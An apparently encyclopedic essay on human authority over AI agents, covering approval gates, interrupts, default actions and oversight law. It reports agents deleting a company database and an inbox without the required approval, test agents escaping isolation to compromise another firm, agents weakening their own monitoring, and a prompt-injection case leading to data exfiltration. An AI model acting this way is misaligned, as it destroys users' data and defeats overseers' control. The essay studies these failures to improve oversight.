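# Human decision authority over advanced AI systems, and whether people can decide in time

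## What it means for people to hold authority over an AI system

Human decision authority over an AI system is the recognised right, backed by a working means, to allow, refuse or stop what the system does. It has become a practical matter with the spread of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without instructions for each step. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces one of the best-known terms for this authority, "meaningful human control", to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapons. Lawyers tend to write of "human oversight" and engineers of a "human in the loop". Whichever term they use, people often confuse having the right to decide with being able to make a good decision in time.

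### A deletion in April 2026

According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS on 24 April 2026. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test copy of the software. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent hit a credential mismatch, found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to have the cloud provider, Railway, delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live data and the backups, which were stored on that volume.

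The agent's written rules barred destructive commands without the user's explicit approval, but no one was asked to confirm the deletion, Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*. According to the provider's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's system ran the command at once because the request carried a valid key, as it would have for any deployment script. Crane had created that key to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data.

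The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick by ordinary standards. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a set of cautionary cases from the English accountancy body ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent at the time but could not intervene. Crane's own post does not mention this. After an outage of more than thirty hours, Railway restored the data from its own disaster backups, so the deletion had remained reversible for longer than anyone at PocketOS had believed.

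### Authority, alignment and monitoring

Crane had a recognised right to refuse the deletion but no working means of doing so. It is just as common for people to have the means to stop a system but no right to use them. For *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Perez reports that nobody stopped the system in roughly eighty per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the reason depended on the type of harm. For informational, economic and societal harms, the reason was mostly legal or institutional, because no one had the standing to order a halt. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. A collection of harms leaves out the cases in which someone stepped in early enough, so the eighty per cent probably overstates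 how often stopping fails in general, and the split between missing right and missing means is the more useful finding.

An AI system's access is a poor substitute for a person's authorization. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a system's access to data from its right to use tools and take actions, and distinguishes between recommendation, decision and execution. Railway checked the key, but nothing in the process established whether anyone at PocketOS had decided to delete anything.

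Decision authority also differs from alignment, which means that an AI system pursues what its makers or users intend. In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) supposed that researchers keep the alignment problem under control and that AI then outperforms people at basically all jobs. Firms would still have strong economic reasons to give AI more and more decisions, because AI-run companies would move faster and need less management. Armies and governments might follow. People could then decide less and less even if every system did roughly what someone intended. Conversely, a badly aligned system may remain under human authority as long as its actions need a person's consent and it cannot get around that requirement.

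Delegating tasks to an AI system does not by itself give away authority over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people can delegate a great deal and still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes a problem when people lose these.

Monitoring an AI system does not in itself give a person authority over it, though it can look that way from the outside. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as requiring both monitoring and intervening. They hold that intervening depends on having enough understanding to see that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They warn that poor designs leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Liu and Xu offer a medical test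 of this power. If a physician disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must provide a way to change it, and the changed diagnosis must be the one that takes effect.

### Approving, watching, and setting goals

People usually hold authority over an AI system in one of three ways. A person may approve each action before it happens, which is called being "in the loop", or watch the system run and step in when needed, which is called being "on the loop". A person may also set goals and limits beforehand and review the results, an arrangement that has no settled name.

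Agent software combines several forms of human authority. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the infrastructure around language-model agents, lists approval before an action, review after it, and a hybrid in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it halt for human input. The hybrid uses escalation, which means passing a decision from an automated check to a person. For robots and other physical systems, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) adds the power to pause or stop the system at any time and to take direct control of it.

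In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure the difference that matters. Their causal test is whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a necessary part of the process, or a "gate". If it would, and the person could have prevented or changed the result, the person is a "switch", able to correct a process that runs without them. An older scale of automation has one level at which the computer acts if a human approves and, directly above it, a level at which the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux see the step between these levels as a change in kind, although it is one increment among others on the scale.

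The scheme also shows that people in the third arrangement cannot change an individual decision as it happens. They can read the logs every week and change how the system behaves the next week, or set limits in advance on what it may do at all. In one of the scheme's examples, a driver has all three kinds of authority in a single journey. The car asks the driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only adjust the braking thresholds beforehand.

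The test is useful in cases where people believed they had a gate. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email, but it began deleting her inbox. Yue said "I couldn't stop it from my phone" (quoted in Willison, 2026) and had to run to the computer. ICAEW reports her later explanation that the real inbox was so large that the agent lost the original instruction. Yue never had a gate under Baum and Laux's definition, because her instruction asked for confirmation but the agent could delete email without it. Crane drew much the same lesson from the PocketOS case and asked providers to require confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and to enforce them in their own systems rather than in text that the model may or may not follow.

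A person whose approval an AI system needs before it can act provides no oversight if they approve everything. For this reason, Baum and Laux class oversight proper as a corrective role that requires preparation and the capacity to intervene. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) take the same view of routine approval in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, a three-month study of eight university tutors who checked an AI learning assistant. Routine approval results partly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence is against it, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests for approval.

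Designers respond by asking people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common filter in which one set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another lets low-risk actions through, and a person sees only the rest. The rules sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could reverse it. This shifts some of the authority to whoever wrote the rules.

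### The action that waits and the action that continues

An approval gate holds an action until a person allows it. An interrupt lets a person halt an action that is already under way. The two look alike on an organisation chart, but a slow response at a gate delays the action, while a slow interrupt lets harm continue. If a deletion needs a manager's signature and the manager is away until Monday, the deletion waits until Monday. If an agent is deleting messages from an inbox and its owner is two rooms away, it keeps deleting them until the owner reaches the computer.

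An interrupt prevents irreversible harm only if the response time is shorter than the time left before the critical decision point. Response time runs from the start of a problem until a human decision about it takes effect, so it includes noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and getting to the control. The critical decision point is the moment after which nobody can undo an action, or a step in building an AI system, at acceptable cost. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, and the provider heard of it some minutes later. The loss would have been permanent without backups that Crane did not know Railway could restore.

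The contrast has exceptions. When the action is protective, such as shutting out an intruder, waiting for a sleeping manager to approve it also reduces safety. Stopping can also do damage. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button needlessly can injure riders, and treats process plants separately because they need to be shut down in sequence.

Human authority also depends heavily on the default action, which is what happens if no human decision arrives in time. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), escalation suspends the agent until the higher authority answers, however long that takes. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an unanswered request ends in termination or a hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lets designers choose between reminding the person, aborting, and proceeding with a safe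 default. If the original action goes ahead when nobody answers, the gate is really an interrupt with a deadline, whatever it is called.

Railway's remedy shows that this sort of interrupt can still be a good one. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through its programming interface now take 48 hours to become final, as those through its dashboard already did. A deletion still goes ahead without anyone's approval if the owner does nothing, but the owner now has two days to object, whereas Crane had nine seconds. This is a small example of a mandatory delay, a waiting period that someone imposes on an AI system or its developer so that people can examine what is about to happen.

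### Single actions and steps in building AI

Critical decision points arise at two levels. At the level of single actions, they include making a payment, launching a military strike and deleting a database. These actions differ in how easily they can be reversed. Nobody can undo a strike, but a bank can sometimes recall a payment, and how much of a deleted database can be recovered depends on the quality of the backups.

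The other level is the development of AI itself, which includes decisions to start a training run, release a model, or let an AI system build its successor. These decisions are rarer, and people usually have more time to make them, but each one shapes very many later actions. They also vary in how far anyone can reverse them, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one whose files strangers have downloaded.

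Perez recounts a withdrawal of this kind. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July. The means of stopping the models worked, but the right to stop them was in dispute. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent statutory process. An executive order signed a week before had expressly declined to authorise compulsory clearance of new models.

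Events since then have made the question more pressing. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Agents already act faster than people can follow, and the law does little to address this. Although the EU AI Act provides for a "stop" button, only seven of the forty governance instruments Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping. Also in July, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed evaluators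 inside the companies and coordinated checkpoints, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal within the day. Perez objects that pacing leaves open who may stop a system already in operation, and on what evidence.

There are five main views about what should happen to human authority over AI. Schulman proposes a "leash", under which the AI asks a person before every consequential action and the person must understand the reasons before approving it. Others argue that people should set limits in advance and let machines enforce them, because agents may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to react. Advocates of pacing would slow AI down until human decisions can keep up with it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should not build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual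 tasks, or the general-purpose AI that would come before it. Supporters of the fifth view want a handoff, a deliberate transfer of major decisions from people to AI systems. In a discussion of *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter found it hard to believe that people should still be settling economic policy and legal frameworks once radical superintelligence exists. The commenter could, however, imagine good futures in which a single such system enforces hard boundaries and leaves people a great deal of freedom inside them.

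## The case for human approval of every consequential decision

Supporters of human approval want people to keep making the important decisions even after AI systems become better at making them. In December 2023, Schulman presented the leash as a preliminary idea, "deeply flawed in its own ways", to be considered alongside proposals to pause development or avoid dangerous kinds of training, which also had flaws. In a May 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said people might want to be "calling the shots" at a company even if the models were good enough to run it.

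### How the leash would work

Schulman calls the name "leash" a slight misnomer because the AI system enforces it on itself. The system first has to recognise that an action is consequential. Schulman's examples are a transaction of high enough value and a decision that significantly affects a person, such as firing someone. The system then explains the action's reasons, benefits and drawbacks to a person, who must approve the action before it goes ahead. The person has to understand the explanation rather than just click "Okay", so the system may have to teach them the relevant background and perhaps quiz them on it.

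Suppose an AI system that manages a manufacturer's supply chain proposes to drop a supplier the company has used for twenty years. Ordinary approval software would show a manager the proposal and buttons to approve or reject it. Under the leash, the system would have to go through the delivery record with the manager, explain how the switch would affect production, and ask a few questions to check that the manager understood. If the manager does not understand, the action presumably waits. Schulman does not say so, but the requirement to understand would otherwise mean little. A system on a leash could then take only those important actions that it can explain to somebody, which may become a heavy restriction if AI comes to rely on reasoning that few people can follow.

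Schulman thought developers could start at once by training assistants to ask before they spend money or give a password to another site. This would already help against phishing, and Schulman judged the training "challenging, but doable with current alignment tech". A trained habit of asking might hold better than the chat instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost, but the system would still be applying the limit to itself.

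Schulman concedes that requiring human approval slows work down, so firms would press to drop the requirement. Schulman told Patel that if firms with people in the loop lost out to firms without them, governments would have to forbid running a whole company with nobody in the loop, and either every country or every model provider would have to agree to the rule. Schulman considers the most serious flaw to be that, once regulators get involved, every occupation has a reason to lobby for rules that keep AI out of its jobs. Schulman's example is the New York subway, where trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them. Such rules could take away many of the benefits of AI.

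### A duty to obtain consent

The law already has rules for advisers who act for less knowledgeable clients. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes extending these rules to AI agents. An agent would owe its user loyalty, which rules out self-dealing and serving conflicting interests. It would also have to keep the user reasonably informed, without important omissions, and obtain informed consent for important decisions. The aim is to give people "real authority over AI systems, not just nominal control".

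Schulman's quiz tests whether a person has understood the explanation, but they can pass even if the explanation is one-sided. The duty to inform addresses this weakness in the leash. Hendrycks and colleagues would also give people AI forecasts of a proposal's long-term effects, since someone may understand the proposal well without foreseeing them.

They do not ask for human approval of every decision. In war, they think explicit approval may matter more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every low-level engagement. They worry that a commander who faces a stream of requests will just click "accept, accept, accept". They still want a human backstop for key military decisions, because a minor AI error could otherwise start a "flash war", in which reprisals escalate before anyone can intervene.

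### What governments have proposed

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails during Britain's presidency in 2027. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, the public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

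Of the four guardrails, only the one about stepping in concerns decision authority. It would let people interrupt an AI system, but none of the four requires a person to approve anything beforehand. Burnham therefore supports the principle of human control but has not so far proposed requiring prior approval. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these may be more specific.

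In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833 applied to state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure such as dams, water systems and emergency services. Its latest text, in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), would have required a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before it was carried out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) reports that the Senate passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0 and quotes McNerney's view that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans".

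The bill became weaker as it was redrafted. It began as a declaration of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure. A later draft required human approval instead, and exempted only existing systems that a pause would destabilise. The latest text lets an agency's own oversight staff replace approval with periodic review whenever they find approval "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation. Waiting for a person disrupts almost any fast automated system, so this exception could have removed the approval requirement from many of the systems the bill was meant to cover.

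An Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026 (CalMatters). By then McNerney had tried again (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026) with SB 1011, which covered only gas and electricity. The new bill would have directed the state's utilities regulator to require human approval of any AI that is "high risk, safety sensitive, or would have a material operational impact" (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 1011*, 2026). McNerney had it moved to the Senate's inactive file on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026), so neither bill has become law.

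SB 1011 also supports part of Schulman's worry about regulation. Labour unions sponsored the bill, which would have barred AI from displacing utility employees needed for safe, affordable and reliable service. Human approval may still be a good idea for a gas network, but the bill combined safety with job protection, which makes it harder to tell how much approval safety alone requires.

### Four arguments for asking a person

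Supporters of human approval make four arguments, based on irreversible harm, accountability, democratic legitimacy, and uncertainty about an AI system's goals. These arguments justify different amounts of approval.

The argument from irreversible harm is the easiest to put into numbers. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, L the loss that remains after any repair, and k the cost of a review, including the delay. Leaving aside good actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, a gate pays for itself when

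p × c × L > k

Suppose one action in twenty is wrong, a human reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $10. If a wrong action causes a permanent loss of $1,000, review prevents an average loss of $25 per action, which justifies its cost. If a backup reduces the loss to $100, review prevents an average loss of only $2.50 and is not worth $10. This comparison of cost and expected loss resembles the Learned Hand formula in negligence law, which Htin applies to AI in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*. Under that formula, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

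Average outcomes understate the value of waiting when a loss would be permanent. *Metis AI* (2026) cites the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who compare making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. When the outcome is uncertain and the timing is open, whoever acts now gives up the chance to wait and learn more. *SIGMA* (2026) reproduces a specification for model behaviour that applies similar reasoning to the model's own choices. Under that specification, the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when the consequences may be irreversible.

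This reasoning supports requiring human approval only where the harm can't be undone and the action can wait. It gives no reason to delay a large action that people can easily reverse. Sometimes it is better to make the action reversible, as Railway did when it gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Many decisions are only partly reversible. A company can rehire someone it fired by mistake, but it can't give back the months that person spent out of work.

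The accountability argument rests on the idea that somebody should answer for harm that an AI system does. An approval gate identifies a person to hold responsible, even if that person could not have prevented the harm. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge". In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. The driver could interrupt the car but did not approve its decisions beforehand. People who do approve decisions can end up in the same position. Htin gives the example of social workers who use predictive algorithms. Others blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for the bias if they follow it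 and it discriminates.

The argument from accountability establishes that someone must be answerable for a decision, but a person who merely takes the blame can meet that requirement. Accountability is even possible without an approval step. Hendrycks and colleagues would give every AI agent an identifier tied to a legal entity with people behind it, so that victims know whom to pursue. The argument supports human approval only if the approver also knows enough to refuse and is free to do so.

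Burnham also appeals to democratic legitimacy, saying in the statement published by the Prime Minister's Office that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". The implied argument is that people should be able to vote out whoever makes the public decisions they have to live under. This holds even if AI makes better decisions than people do, because making good decisions does not give anyone a mandate to govern.

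Democratic legitimacy is a reason for public control over laws and goals, but not for human approval of every consequential decision. A bank manager who approves a loan has no more of a democratic mandate than a machine does, so legitimacy gives no reason to prefer the manager's approval. An elected government might choose to delegate some decisions to AI, and that seems democratic as long as voters could reverse it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a citizens' assembly could vote on the values that AI systems learn, which would give the public a say without anyone approving individual actions.

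The last argument is that nobody can be sure what an advanced AI system will try to do. In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If developers cannot vouch for a system, it makes sense for someone to check its actions before they take effect, including those that look routine. A good average record may not be very reassuring. Schulman suggested to Patel that AI-run firms might do better than others most of the time but still malfunction badly when something unusual happens.

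Uncertainty is a good reason for human checks, but not for the leash as Schulman describes it. The leash depends on the system to recognise its own consequential actions and explain them honestly, and people should not trust a system with the wrong aims to do either. Schulman avoids this problem only by assuming alignment. If uncertainty is the reason for requiring approval, the approval check has to sit outside the system, and the reviewer needs some source of information besides the system's own account.

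The argument would also lose its force if the uncertainty went away. Schulman told Patel that if researchers had completely solved alignment, and AI were more accountable to people than humans are, letting AI run the firms might be acceptable. He considered that "pretty far out".

### Deciding what counts as consequential

All these proposals need a line between the actions that require a person and the actions that do not. Patel raised this against Schulman: a law that keeps people in the loop for important processes has to define which processes are important. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule that a programmer could implement today. The agent asks a person if

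- its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold, or
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or
- the cost is above a set spending limit.

It is hard to decide what belongs on the list and where to set the limits. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes that the gate blocks safe actions if the categories are too coarse, while categories that are too fine become a burden to maintain. SB 833 was coarse because it covered any plan or action of a covered system, however trivial. SB 1011 left the meaning of "material operational impact" to the regulator, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses thought the regulator might have to decide case by case. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's definition of AI was broad enough to include control systems that utilities have used for decades.

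Even for small office tasks, there is no agreed standard for when an AI agent should ask for approval. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether agents ask for approval when they should. Three computer-science students labelled 156 scenarios for it, and the majority thought the agent should simply act in 69 and ask for approval first in 71. The paper treats these labels as an informed reference point, not as the truth. It also distinguishes asking for permission from asking for a missing fact. An agent that asks which of two files the user means needs information, and the answer does not authorise anything, whereas an agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file needs a decision.

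A harder problem arises when no single step is consequential. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent is allowed to read the invoices, write files and send email. While working, it reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file name is unremarkable. If the user says yes, the auditor receives the data that the user wanted to hold back.

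The rule in the *Guide* does not prevent this. Sending an email is on its list of irreversible actions, so the agent stops and asks for approval. But it asks only whether to send a report to the auditor, and the user has every reason to agree. Requiring approval earlier would hardly help, since copying rows into a private file is harmless and easy to reverse. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent did before and what the user said at the start.

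Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one that a reviewer can see in the request itself. They propose a recorder, separate from the agent, that tracks where each file came from. For a new file, the record includes everything the agent read to make it and where that material came from. Before the file is sent, the reviewer sees the original restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. If the record has a gap, the monitor reports the result as unknown, and in the cautious setting the action stays blocked.

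In a study with 80 volunteers, people with this display approved 24.2 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 55 per cent for people with an ordinary prompt. A plain chronological log brought the figure down to 32.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from showing people the restriction and the history in any form. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the new display did no better than the log. A file's ancestry alone also can't show whether a request is safe, because a legitimate file of totals would come from the same raw rows. Someone still has to check what the agent did with those rows.

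Other harms build up through many small actions. An agent with a $100 limit per payment could make a thousand payments of $99 without asking anyone. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget" to address this. Each action is scored from 0 (for something like reading a database) to 1 (for transmitting a weapons release authorisation). The agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches the budget, it must pause until a person authorises it to continue.

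A budget would catch the thousand payments if each one had a score above zero. It would probably miss the invoices, because reading and copying score close to nothing and one routine email adds little. A workable definition of "consequential" therefore needs a running total for harms that add up, and a record of the user's restrictions for harms that come from combining steps. In the military proposal, developers build the scoring into the agent and commanders set the budget for each mission, so much of the human judgement happens before the agent asks for approval.

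## What a human authority needs in order to work

On 14 September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop does not amount to meaningful human involvement. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals with AI that already affects people's rights, such as software that profiles prisoners or flags workers for disciplinary action. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wants anyone who reviews an automated decision to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that the system's output has not already shaped. Crick, the chief scientific adviser at a British government department, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

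A working human authority needs all of this and several other things, most of which somebody has to arrange before anything goes wrong.

| Part | What it has to provide |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Something the AI system cannot switch off calls a person in |
| Evidence | The person can check the system's account against another source |
| Time | The person can decide before the critical decision point |
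| Competence | The person understands the task, the system and how it fails |
| Right to refuse | Saying no carries no penalty |
| Means of stopping | The refusal takes effect, and the organisation can cope with it |
| Default action | Someone has settled what happens if nobody answers |
| Deputies | A named person takes over if the first does not respond |
| Records | Others can see later who decided what, and on what evidence |
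| Rehearsals | Practice shows whether the other nine parts work |

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes part of this list a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people for credit. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that overseers should have the competence, training and authority for the role.

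Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer should have to decide, whether an employer may punish one who says no, or what the system should do if nobody responds. It also does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU published a law delaying them nine days earlier, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and August 2028 for Annex I systems, which are AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the exact Annex III date as 2 December, so companies have about a year before the first of these duties binds them.

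### Calling a person in and giving them evidence

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, groups cases of failed human oversight by the mistaken assumption behind each one. One assumption is that a system will hand over control when it meets something unusual. Even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no way to ask for help, and some systems do not register the problem at all. In 2018 Britain's healthcare regulator raised concerns about Babylon Health's symptom checker, which had failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks and so would not have alerted a doctor to them.

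The trigger therefore has to be outside the system. A bank can hold any payment above a limit, and a cloud provider can hold any deletion, whatever the agent concludes about its own request. Recital 73 also calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents weakened their own monitoring, which is a practical reason for this precaution. The trigger can also be a person who has lost a benefit or been turned down for a job. They may notice an error that no sensor would pick up, but they can report it only if they know that AI played a part and have somewhere to complain.

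Once a person has arrived, they need information to judge by. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three questions: whether the relevant information reaches the overseer in time, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The overseer needs at least one source that the AI system did not produce, such as the cloud provider's log, a separate instrument, or a phone call to the supplier whose contract the system proposes to end, because the system's own explanation is not enough.

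This independence can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. OpenAI pays contractors to grade its models' answers, and several lost their jobs for having AI do the grading, according to a 404 Media report cited in *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026). In those cases, AI was doing the checking that a human was supposed to do.

### Capacity to intervene and feasibility of intervening

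Gaube and colleagues distinguish a person's capacity to intervene from the feasibility of the intervention. Capacity covers the person's permissions, skills, willingness, understanding of the situation and coordination with anyone who shares the job. Feasibility depends on whether an intervention is available at that moment and would deal with the risk. It also depends on how much effort and money the intervention would take, and on any reputational damage or new dangers it would cause.

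Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort brain scans by urgency, and the clinical lead notices that the tool is missing bleeds. The lead knows the field, has the authority to suspend the tool and is willing to do so. But the hospital has since cut the staff who used to sort scans by hand, and suspending the tool would leave a hundred patients waiting overnight. The lead has the capacity to intervene, but the intervention is barely feasible. The hospital needs spare radiologists or an agreement with another hospital to take the scans; more training would not help. At a different hospital, a junior technician might have an off switch within reach but no permission to use it. Intervention is feasible there, but the technician lacks the capacity to intervene, which a rule change could quickly fix.

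The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that organisations usually automate decisions to speed them up, which leaves little time for the person who is supposed to check them. How much time that person needs depends on the judgement. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, while deciding whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer.

A competent overseer knows what the role involves. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers received risk scores for domestic violence, reportedly often without enough training to interpret them or to know how much weight to give them. The EDPS recommends showing overseers real examples of the system's failures during training, because research has found that this reduces automation bias. Employers have to continue this training, since relying on AI can weaken the skills needed to oversee it.

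A formal right to refuse is worth little if using it damages the person's career. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were formally responsible for reviewing each notice, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many processed notices without a proper review.

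People may also side with their employer without any threat. The EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Protecting overseers from punishment is necessary but may therefore not be enough. An overseer whose pay and promotion depend on the system's output probably needs a different line manager as well.

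The controls for stopping an AI system also have to be as specific as the decision to stop it. A hospital may want to suspend its scanning tool for one type of patient, but it cannot if the only off switch covers the whole department. If the only way to stop a system is far broader than the problem, the person in charge will hesitate to use it, or will use it and cause harm elsewhere.

### If nobody answers

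Somebody has to choose the default action before the emergency, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, H the harm from carrying out a wrong action, and D the harm from failing to carry out a right one. Refusal is the better default when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If one proposed action in twenty is wrong, refusal is the better default only when H is more than nineteen times D. The ratio of H to D varies greatly between fields.

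Refusal is a suitable default for most decisions to deploy an AI model. Suppose a company's safety board has to approve a release but cannot meet until the following week. Waiting would cost the company a few days of sales, while releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download could do lasting harm. The potential harm is so much larger than the cost of waiting that the company should not release the model until the board approves it.

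In defence, either shooting or holding fire by default can be deadly. Suppose a ship's defence system detects what looks like an incoming missile and the commander does not respond in time. The crew may die if the default is to hold fire, but the ship may bring down an airliner if the default is to shoot. A navy could reasonably choose to shoot by default in a war zone closed to civilian aircraft and to hold fire everywhere else. It could also set different defaults for different actions within the same engagement. Shooting down a missile cannot wait, but striking its launch site usually can, and a strike also risks a wider war. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) makes a compatible proposal for military AI, which would allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations, with safeguards, and require human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation.

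A machine can sometimes have a safer option than either going ahead or stopping. If an automated insulin pump's readings become implausible while a patient with type 1 diabetes is asleep, stopping insulin altogether can endanger the patient within hours, and a large dose based on a false reading can do so even sooner. A moderate fixed rate that the patient's doctor chose beforehand is safer than either. For many machines, "a safe state" in Article 14 has to mean something like this.

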